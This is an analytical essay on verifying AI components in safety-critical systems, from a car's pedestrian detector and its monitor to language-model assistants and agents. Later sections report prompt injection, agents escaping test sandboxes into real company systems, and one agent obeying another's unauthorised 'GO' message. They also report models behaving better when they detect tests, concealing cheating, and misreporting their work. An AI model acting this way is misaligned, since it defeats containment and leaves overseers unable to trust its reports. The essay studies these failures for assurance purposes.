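The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, but adding the autoencoder brought them within it. This supports the idea that engineers can verify a combination whose central element would fail by itself. However, while false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972, so the autoencoder removed nine correct detections for every false one. Some of the false detections were real children whom the detector had outlined poorly, so braking for them would have been right.

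The test images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and the construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. The developers had trained the autoencoder on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so it presumably rejected the worker because he looked unfamiliar. A novelty detector is supposed to reject unfamiliar inputs, but road workers are a foreseeable part of a car's environment.

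The autoencoder was also unreliable for objects closer than ten metres, so Borg and colleagues switched it off at that range. An earlier version examined the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall or fog, but it could not reject unfamiliar objects because the background dominated the result. SMIRK also continues to reject any object it has rejected once, so one mistaken rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

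In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked immediately in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them because too little distance was left. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with other objects, but those objects were simple shapes such as cubes and cones. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator offered little variety. SMIRK is decent evidence that a learned monitor can have checkable requirements within a full assurance case, but weak evidence about how well one would work on a real road.

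### False alarms and missing fallbacks

When the element is usually right, even a good monitor can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the detector makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A monitor that catches 99 of them but also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct results would raise 198 false alarms, twice the number of real ones. If every alarm made the car brake, drivers would soon switch the system off. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

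A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer or, at night, turn up its headlights. Either action gives the detector a better image.

Simplex also needs a safe state that the system can reach, as the car behind the lorry can by stopping. SMIRK has no such state when its monitor flags a detection as unreliable, because braking might cause a rear-end collision and failing to brake might kill someone. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier plan in which SMIRK would ask the driver to take over. But SMIRK acts less than four seconds before a collision. At 50 km/h, with the brakes assumed earlier, a driver warned four seconds before the collision could stop in time if they responded after two seconds. If they took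 three seconds, they would hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

F3269 disallows operation wherever no recovery function exists. For an emergency brake, this means the driver has no automatic braking in some conditions. A driverless taxi could not enter those conditions, and would need a way to stop safely if they arose during a journey. That fallback would also need verification, as the pull-over by Cruise's taxi shows.

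## When the AI element changes after verification

Evidence about the detector, the monitor and the fallback describes them as they were when the engineers tested them. The fourth premise of the subsystem approach is that the element in service still behaves as the verified one did. The roads may change while the model stays the same, the car maker may replace the model with a retrained one, or the model may keep learning in the car. How much of the earlier evidence survives depends on which of these happens:

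| Evidence | The roads change | The car maker retrains the model | The model learns in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Valid up to the largest crowd tested | Valid if the model structure and processor stay the same | Valid if learning takes no processor time from the detector |
| Proofs about the network | Valid | Void until the solver runs again | Void after the first update |
| Miss rates by day and by night | Valid for familiar scenes | Void until the engineers repeat the test | Void after the first update |
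| Overall miss rate | Needs recalculating | Void until the engineers repeat the test | Void after the first update |
| Tests of the tracker and planner with inserted errors | Valid for the errors tested | Valid for the errors tested | Valid for the errors tested |

### A fixed model in a changing world

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the data the system receives in operation. According to the National Academies, one cause is that rare situations become common. Training lowers the average error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, so errors increase when the mix changes. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans.

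The detector that missed 2% of pedestrians by day and 22% by night had an overall miss rate of 3%, because only 5% of its test pedestrians appeared at night. If the car maker starts selling the car in northern Norway, perhaps 40% of pedestrians there will appear in the dark during winter. The overall miss rate R is the average of the rates r in each condition, weighted by the share w of pedestrians who appear in it:

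R = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ = 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 22% = 10%

The miss rate has more than tripled, although nobody has changed the detector. If Norwegian nights resemble the nights in the test images, the separate rates are still correct, and the engineers can calculate the overall rate from them without another test.

This does not work for things missing from the test images, such as a new kind of scooter, because nobody has measured a rate for them. The shift can also come from the system's own hardware. In an example from the National Academies, a robot's success rate at grasping objects drops drastically when the shape of its gripper changes. A new type of windscreen glass might affect the pedestrian detector similarly.

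Images from the road have no labels, so engineers cannot directly count the people the detector misses. They can instead count how often drivers brake hard when the detector has reported nobody, and label a sample of clips of those events if the number rises.

### Why retraining is not a local repair

Engineers can respond to a shift by collecting new images and retraining the model, but they can't confine the resulting changes as they could in conventional software. There, a programmer who wants the planner to leave more room for wheelchair users can add a rule for them, and a reviewer can trace what else the rule affects.

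In *Machine Learning*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) called this problem entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) explains that adding, losing or disturbing a single input may make an entire model useless. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a longer paper from Google by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, applies the principle to training settings and the choice of data as well as inputs.

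A toy model shows how new data can change old answers. It gives each image patch a score:

score = θ₁ · u + θ₂ · w

Here u measures how upright the shape is, and w is 1 if wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. The engineers train it on a standing person (u = 1, w = 0), a person pushing a bicycle (u = 1, w = 1) and a parked bicycle (u = 0, w = 1). The label is 1 for the people and 0 for the bicycle alone. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the model fits all three exactly, but it misses wheelchair users (u = 0, w = 1). The engineers therefore add two pictures of wheelchair users, labelled 1, and retrain. The total squared error is now smallest with θ₁ = 0.71 and θ₂ = 0.57:

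| Patch | Old score | New score | Effect at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | 0 | 0.57 | Now detected |
| Parked bicycle | 0 | 0.57 | Now a false alarm |
| Person partly hidden by a car (u = 0.6, w = 0) | 0.60 | 0.43 | Now missed |

None of the new pictures showed a partly hidden person, but the model uses the same θ₁ for everybody. A real detector has millions of parameters and can learn to distinguish wheelchairs from bicycles, so most of its answers will probably stay the same. "Everything" is an exaggeration in that sense, and Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and do not measure how much usually changes. But engineers cannot tell from the new pictures which answers will change, so they have to test the whole detector again.

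### Fewer errors, but different ones

The engineers might compare the old and new detectors on the same 10,000 test cases, each of which is an image with one pedestrian. The old detector makes 300 errors and the new one makes 200, but 120 of the new detector's errors are on cases that the old one got right:

| | New detector right | New detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 9,580 | 120 |
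| Old detector wrong | 220 | 80 |

Accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, while 1.2% of cases get worse. The system as a whole may get worse too. The images might come from 200 encounters of 50 images each, in which the old detector never missed more than three in a row. The 120 new misses might be 12 runs of ten, each in a different encounter and all involving people in the same kind of reflective jacket. Since the car fails to brake after ten misses in a row, it would now fail in 12 of the 200 encounters, compared with none before.

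Even removing an error from the detector can do harm if another part of the system still corrects for it. The old detector was overconfident at night, so the engineers added a correction that lowered a night-time confidence of 0.9 to 0.7. If the retrained detector is well calibrated at night and nobody removes the correction, its confidences will be too low. A tracker that treats errors as independent and allows at most a 1% chance of error needs two rectangles at 0.9 to confirm a person, but four at 0.7. It then confirms each person two images later, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 0.9 metres.

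Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem when one model's output is another's input. The second model may have been fitted to the first one's miscalibration, so correcting the first without warning can disrupt the second. A common precaution is to keep using a frozen copy of the first model until someone has checked the new one, but they note that the copy can become out of date and that maintaining several versions costs money.

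Contracts between the parts prevent such failures only if they cover everything the other parts depend on. A limit on runs of misses would have ruled out the detector with the 12 long runs. The contracts would also need to tie the night-time correction to one version of the model.

### Models that learn in service

Shadab, Kulkarni and Salado (2021), in *Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems*, make a more fundamental objection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

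1. Engineers test a system on inputs that resemble those it will meet in operation, and infer that it will respond to the real ones in the same way.
2. This inference requires the system to be behaviour-preserving, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs throughout its life.
3. Apart from wear, a conventional system's behaviour changes only when something outside it causes the change, such as maintenance or a redesign. A learning system can change its own behaviour.
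4. After such a change, earlier tests and models of the system may no longer represent it.
5. Current verification strategies therefore do not suit systems that learn.

They add that every test is also an opportunity for the system to learn. For example, the car maker could have the detector raise its confidence threshold by 0.01 each time a driver overrides the brake. A test engineer who checks the override 30 times would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. At 0.8, the earlier detector missed 60 of 3,000 pedestrians, three times the limit. The order of the tests would then matter, because a detector might pass the miss-rate test before the override tests but fail it afterwards.

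Engineers can undo what a software system learns during a test by saving a copy of its parameters beforehand and restoring it afterwards. Shadab and colleagues worry that engineers would have to clear everything the system has learned, which seems too pessimistic for software. A saved copy does not help once customers are driving the cars, because each car may learn something different.

As an alternative, Shadab and colleagues propose that engineers treat verification results as a belief about the system, expressed as a probability distribution, and update that belief as the system changes. Engineers might start out 95% sure that the brake meets its limit. If each update has a 1% chance of making the brake miss that limit, they should be only 70% sure after 30 updates (0.95 × 0.99³⁰), unless new tests restore their confidence. This represents their uncertainty better than a certificate that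 stays the same, but nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. Shadab and colleagues only sketch the method, and they warn that uncertainty can multiply when engineers have to verify the changing models they use for verification.

Their other proposals are less settled. For a system that learns entirely new skills, they suggest verifying the functions that make learning possible and validating the results directly against users' needs. They leave open how many tests this would take. They also speculate that design and verification may need to merge, with success criteria that change during testing. Flexible criteria would make it easier for a team to excuse a failure.

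Shadab and colleagues define an AI-enabled system by its ability to learn, and the argument is convincing for models that learn in service. The pedestrian detector, however, returns the same output for the same image while its parameters are frozen, so it is behaviour-preserving in their sense. They also warn that a system can "learn how to pass the test" when engineers reuse the same tests with each deployment. That warning does apply to a model that is frozen in service but that the car maker keeps retraining.

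### Freezing the model and verifying again

Developers usually respond to these problems by freezing the model, controlling its versions and repeating the verification before each replacement. The first issue of the draft aviation standard ED-324 covers only models that do not adapt in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its own proposal takes the same position. It requires offline learning, controlled and documented updates, and monitoring by operators in service. These measures depend on the developer controlling the model, which may not be the case with a general-purpose model from an outside supplier.

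A frozen system cannot change itself, but verifying each new version can take a lot of testing. If the car maker retrained the detector every month and needed 33,300 failure-free encounters each time, it would have to collect about 400,000 encounters a year.

Repeated testing also increases the chance that a bad detector passes by luck. A detector that misses exactly 1% of pedestrians has about a 3.5% chance of missing 20 or fewer of 3,000. If the team tests 12 such versions in a year, each on new images, the chance that at least one passes is about a third.

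Some of the old evidence can still be useful. The engineers can run both detectors on new images and label only those where one reports a person and the other does not. In the example above, these are 340 of the 10,000 images. The detectors are either both right or both wrong about each of the other 9,660, so the engineers can tell from the 340 labels alone that the new detector makes 100 fewer errors. If the old detector's miss rate of 3% is still correct for the new images, the new detector's rate is 2%. This method works best when the detectors rarely disagree, and it does not replace the test for long runs of misses.

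### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers seek approval for future changes along with the device. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

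The plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, which explains these parts in detail, recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. If a new version fails to meet the preset criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA also asks how developers will avoid learning too much about reused test data, and whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

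Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparing it only with the previous version would allow small losses in performance to add up. If each update could lower a device's sensitivity by one percentage point and still pass, ten updates could take it from 95% to 85%.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, the retrained model meets these criteria and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing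 predictions.

The FDA is more open than EASA to learning in service. It will consider plans for automatic updates, including updates that differ between hospitals or patients, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change the system. For the detector with the adjustable threshold, engineers could allow only values between 0.50 and 0.55. Raising the threshold only removes rectangles, so testing for misses at 0.55 and false alarms at 0.50 would cover every value in between. Engineers have no comparable shortcut when learning changes millions of parameters.

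The two regulators differ less on models that developers retrain offline. Both expect the developer to control and document each change, but the FDA can approve the test procedure once and let the manufacturer apply it to later versions. A change plan therefore reduces the number of applications to the FDA more than the amount of testing.

### The retraining loop

Plans of this kind cover changes that a manufacturer can foresee. The National Academies are also concerned with open worlds, where a system will meet new kinds of objects even within its operational design domain. They think such systems will always need an outer loop of novelty detection, data collection and retraining. When a new kind of vehicle appears, for example, the developers must also collect images of it for verification and modify the planner to respond appropriately. Because the loop extends beyond the AI element, the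 interfaces and system-level claims may also need to be checked again.

The loop of collecting data, retraining and retesting can be slow. If a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, meets a new type of delivery robot once every 10,000 hours, it records 100 encounters a day. Collecting 20,000 for training and 3,000 for testing would take 230 days. A fleet of 10,000 cars would need 63 years, so its maker would have to stage most of the encounters. Until the new version is ready, the cars need a safe way to handle the robots. The National Academies suggest leaving a very large margin around any unfamiliar object that looks able to move.

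Engineers can still finish verifying each version against its current requirements, but the result applies only to that version and to the conditions its test data represent. Engineers have to keep checking whether those conditions hold.

Frequent retraining also limits how much evidence a fleet's driving can provide about each version. If the car maker replaces the detector every month, a million cars will run each version for about 30 million hours in total. Even with no failures, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one per 10 million hours, a bound 100 times higher than one per billion hours.

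## When the AI element is most of the system

The emergency brake contains one trained model, surrounded by conventional programs. Engineers can read those programs, derive the detector's requirements from what they tolerate, and rely on them when the detector errs. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the ratio of conventional engineering to AI strongly affects how engineers can assure a system. Their scale runs from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". They do not discuss the four premises of the subsystem approach, but each step up their scale puts more strain on them:

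| AI's share | Example | What weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | A self-driving car with conventional planning and control | Claims about the whole system (premise 3), if the model's errors come in runs |
| Several AI elements in a system with one purpose | Logistics | Premise 3 again, because parts that work separately can fail through complexity and coupling |
| Most functions, inside a thin conventional wrapper | An assistant built on a bought-in language model | Checkable requirements (premise 2), and the match between the tested and the running model (premise 4) |
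| Nearly everything | A general-purpose model that operates a computer | Premises 2, 3 and 4, because nobody can list the interfaces and tests may not resemble use |

The first premise, that the definitions do not depend on technology, holds no matter how much of the system is AI. But validation requires a specific intended use, and a general-purpose model has none until somebody builds a product with it.

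### Driving learned end to end

A car can rank high on this scale without a language model. In an end-to-end driving system, one trained model turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking commands. If the car maker replaced the detector, tracker and planner with such a model, the detection and track interfaces would disappear, along with many of the checks described earlier. Engineers could no longer set a limit on consecutive missed detections, compare detection confidences between day and night, or corrupt a label to see how the planner responds.

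The model's requirement would be almost the same as the car's, which is to stop for pedestrians. Engineers can check that requirement only by testing nearly the whole system at once. Faisandier and Adcock's objection to a single global validation then applies. If the car hits a dummy, engineers can't easily tell whether the model overlooked it, misjudged its distance, or registered it correctly but didn't request braking.

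Recordings also become less useful. The detector returns the same rectangles for an image whatever the car does next, so engineers can test it on images from any car with the same camera. An end-to-end model has to be tested while it drives, because each command changes what the camera films next. If its steering leaves the car pointing one degree away from the lane at 50 km/h, the car drifts sideways by 0.24 metres a second, or almost a metre in four seconds. In a recording, the drift never builds up because every image comes from where the human driver put the car. To test for the 33,300 failure-free encounters, the engineers would need real driving or a simulator whose images change realistically in response to the model's commands.

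An end-to-end design removes some faults. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever it changed her label, and a system that passes no labels between programs can't fail in that way. An end-to-end model may well drive better than separate parts would, but showing this takes more work.

Developers can restore some of the checks by having the model output detected people and distances alongside its commands. These outputs help with diagnosis, but the braking command may not depend on them. A conventional emergency brake with its own radar is a stronger safeguard, because its monitor needs only speed and distance. The car then has an internal interface again, between the model and the monitor.

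### An assistant built on a bought-in model

A language model continues text by repeatedly calculating which piece is likely to come next and adding it. Developers train it on a huge collection of text, then adjust it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

Suppose the car maker buys access to such a model and builds an assistant for its phone app. A driver describes a fault, and the assistant advises whether the car is safe to drive and books a workshop visit. The car maker writes a prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation). A small program adds relevant pages from the owner's manual, and the supplier's model does almost everything else.

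The supplier did not build the model for a particular task, so the car maker has to define its purpose and identify the hazards. It can do this for the assistant, since telling a driver with failing brakes to carry on is clearly dangerous. For general office work, Bloomfield and Rushby note, correctness is hard both to specify and to check, and people rely on "I know it when I see it". Correctness is easier to specify for the assistant, but not in every case. If a driver writes that the brake pedal "feels a bit soft", the cause might be worn pads or a leaking pipe, and two mechanics might give different but acceptable answers.

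The engineers can still write some checkable requirements. Suppose the manual lists 40 faults for which the driver must stop at once, and the assistant must say so in more than 99% of conversations about each. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 conversations per fault with no failures, or 12,000 in total. Someone has to judge every free-text answer, including ambiguous ones like "drive only if you have to".

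A second language model could do the first sorting. If it flags 2% of the good answers, people have to read about 240 good answers, plus any bad ones it catches. The engineers also need evidence that it rarely passes a dangerous answer. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, they need to test it on about 60 known dangerous answers, and it must catch every one.

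Correcting the failures may barely reduce the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that further training and better prompts will always be imperfect because language models have huge numbers of individually rare defects. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 defects, each of which spoils one conversation in 10 million. Together they spoil one in 1,000. A test of 12,000 conversations would reveal about 12 defects, and repairing those would leave 9,988 and almost the same failure rate. This example is pessimistic, because one repair may also remove many similar defects. To find out, the engineers would need to test the repaired assistant on new conversations.

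The external checks that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend will probably involve more AI here too, although conventional software can handle some of them, such as confirming that a proposed appointment exists and that the workshop is open. Engineers can also run several copies of the model on slightly different inputs, such as the same question from customers with different names, and compare the answers.

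### Instructions and data in the same text

At the detection interface, the tracker receives rectangles only as numbers, so a rectangle cannot carry an instruction to ignore the next one. The assistant has no such separation between data and instructions. Its model receives the car maker's prompt, the driver's question, the manual pages and a workshop's reply as one sequence of text, and any part of that text can influence what the model does.

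A format check can confirm that the workshop's reply is valid text of a permitted length, but it cannot distinguish "we are closed on Monday" from "tell the customer to ignore the warning light", because both are ordinary English. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove useful ones from the manual, such as "stop the car and switch off the engine". Engineers need to know which instructions the assistant should pass on, which it should follow and which it should disregard, and this depends on who wrote them and why.

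Database designers solved a similar problem by separating commands from data, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. Developers of language models can mark the source of each piece of text and train the model to give the car maker's prompt priority. But the model learns this only as a tendency, with an error rate that engineers have to treat like the detector's miss rate.

Someone may deliberately plant instructions in the data, which security engineers call prompt injection, but such instructions can also appear without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. In one case, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), an unreleased model passed on unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI's own and to conceal cheating. OpenAI warned that the reports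 describe single instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

The car maker has more control over outputs. If the booking program accepts only a workshop, a date, a time and a registration number, a stray instruction can do no worse there than book the wrong appointment. The advice to the driver is still free text, and no comparable rule protects it.

### When the supplier changes the model

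The assistant's model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace it even if the car maker changes nothing. If the model passes all 12,000 conversations in March and the supplier replaces it in April, the car maker's evidence is about a model the assistant no longer uses.

A newer model may also be worse for a particular use. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. The supplier's tests caught these problems, but they measured general behaviour and could easily miss a small decline in advice about brake faults.

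The car maker can ask the supplier to keep one version available until an agreed date. It can also test the assistant every night on a new sample of 500 questions from a larger collection. Suppose one answer in 500 is normally dangerous, and an update raises this to five in 500. An alarm set to sound at four or more dangerous answers would catch the change on the first night about 73% of the time and would sound falsely about once every seven or eight weeks. Even if the alarm caught the change on the first night, the new model would already have been advising drivers for up to a day.

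Bloomfield and Rushby want suppliers to give the companies that carry the risk a way to obtain assurance evidence and connect their own checks. This would help the car maker decide which tests to repeat, but the car maker would still have to repeat them.

### Agents and the list of interfaces

An agent is a language model that uses tools. A conventional program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is done.

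The engineers could list all six interfaces of the emergency brake before they built it. If they give the assistant a browser so that it can compare repair prices, every website becomes a possible interface. If the assistant can run code, it can write new programs during operation, which adds parts to the system that no engineer has reviewed. Even with ten tools and 20 steps, it could make 10²⁰ different sequences of tool calls, not counting differences in what it enters into each tool.

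Engineers therefore cannot specify what will cross each interface. They have to specify a perimeter instead, for example that the agent can reach three approved websites and nothing else. This requires that no other interfaces exist. To verify that, engineers have to look for other interfaces, and failing to find one does not prove that there are none.

A system that is mostly AI can also meet its requirements and still be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that harm may come from what a system can do rather than from a failure. For example, an agent that helps someone find weaknesses in a computer system may be working as specified, whether that person intends to fix them or exploit them.

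### Boundaries that failed in 2026

To test whether models can break into computer systems, developers give them exercises with fictional targets. These tests depend on a boundary between the exercise and the outside world, and in the summer of 2026 two developers disclosed that this boundary had failed.

The AI developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

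This is a mismatch in Lewis and colleagues' sense, because each company lacked information that would have prevented it. An ordinary interface test could have exposed it, and Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. The small number of affected runs gives little assurance about the boundary, because a run in which the model never tried an open connection would have ended normally.

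OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July in which agents got out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had tested the isolation in advance, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. Engineers can estimate how often rain will get through a windscreen seal, because rain hits the seal at random. An agent that searches for a way to finish its task may find a flaw that random inputs would almost never hit.

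The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service. Agents could then use each other's discoveries, so the runs were no longer independent. A claim that a thousand separate runs had each stayed within bounds would have depended on an interface that OpenAI didn't intend to exist.

Some of the messages show why instructions in text are hard to control. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message had the expected form, and the first agent treated it as authorisation and continued.

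A requirement specifying what the agents should do when a task cannot be solved might have reduced the pressure to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. An agent needs a way to stop and report that it is stuck, just as a detector blinded by the sun can report that its image is unusable. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for stopping and reporting this.

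OpenAI later measured how often the model compromises infrastructure in this test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside ChatGPT's wrapper, meaning the product's prompt and surrounding software. This suggests the wrapper is effective, if the figure holds outside OpenAI's own tests. It also means that evidence about the model alone does not carry over to the product, nor does evidence about the product carry over to another company's wrapper.

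The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI traces the first messages between agents to May, so the evidence of how the behaviour began comes mainly from the company.

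### When a model recognises a test

A language model with frozen parameters cannot learn between testing and use, but test text may differ from ordinary text in ways that change the model's behavior.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models' written reasoning often mentions being tested. They also found that the models hide their actions less often when their reasoning mentions this. A model may therefore do well on a test partly because it detects that it is being tested.

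Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of ordinary tasks, but in only 0.1% of those where its reasoning identifies a test. Engineers run 10,000 test tasks, and it identifies 9,000 of them:

| | Tasks | Permissions exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test | 9,000 | 9 |
| Not identified | 1,000 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 29 |

The measured rate is 0.29%, about a seventh of the rate in use. More tests of the same kind would make this figure more precise without correcting it. The engineers can get a closer estimate by using only the second row, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

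In the Anthropic incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for a test. One model's reasoning treated the 2026 date on the machines as proof that the environment was staged. Another identified its target as real and continued anyway, and the most recent of the three stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that falsely telling a model it is in a simulation can make a test dangerous.

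Tests can also miss behaviour for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had revealed failures that the tests before release missed. Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

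### The case for external checks

Bloomfield and Rushby say that aligning opaque models, or training them to act as people intend, is intractable. Besides the external monitors described earlier, they want partitions that limit what a model can reach. They also want regulators to focus on the deployed system and encourage assurance cases for it, instead of relying on benchmark scores for the model.

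OpenAI's investigation supports them in part. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the incident. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a new incident would be a fairer test.

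These monitors rely on reasoning that people or other models can read. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Bloomfield and Rushby require a checker to be more reliable than the system it checks. Nobody has shown that this is possible for an agent that does a week of office work, and without a definition of correct work, it is unclear how anyone would show it.

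They also argue that alignment is intractable, but they do not demonstrate it. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board and declined to take part, and Anthropic's latest model stopped without being told to. Training evidently affects how models behave in such situations, but the effect was not reliable enough to make the outer checks unnecessary.

### Safety cases from the developers

Developers combine the two approaches. They train the model to behave well, contain it in case the training fails, and monitor it in case the containment fails. To justify the combination, they have begun to borrow the safety case, an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries.

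OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include these measures:

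- Developers clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- Automated graders do not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
- Engineers use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own containment and then close the gaps.
- Developers keep records that nobody can alter, and an alert can pause a run automatically.
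- They track whether models recognise tests and set a level at which this blocks further progress.

These are sensible practices, and several address a specific failure from July. But the guidelines cover only training, not the later use of the model inside or outside the company. We also can't calculate the probability that the system is safe from a list of practices. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and hoped ideally to put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Aviation also relies on rigorous development, but it can draw on decades of service with similar software.

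OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to deployment. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system matter more. However, much of the evidence for alignment comes from the isolated stage, where the model may recognise that it is being tested. Test results are therefore the weakest guide to behaviour in use for alignment, even though alignment becomes more important after release.

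It is also unclear how quickly people need to respond to alerts about an agent. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Engineers could calculate that a tenth of a second was enough for the monitor in the car that approached a stationary lorry, but they cannot do the same calculation for an agent without knowing how much harm it could do in 30 minutes.

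The car maker needs its own assurance case for its assistant's advice about a soft brake pedal, because the supplier's safety case would not cover whether that advice is sound. The car maker can make this case easier to write by giving the model less to do. Brake engineers could write 40 approved answers and have the model only choose among them. The assistant would then be a classifier, and engineers could measure its error rate because each test question would have a right answer. A conventional program could reject any output that is not an approved answer. However, drivers would lose the free conversation that was probably the reason for buying a language model.
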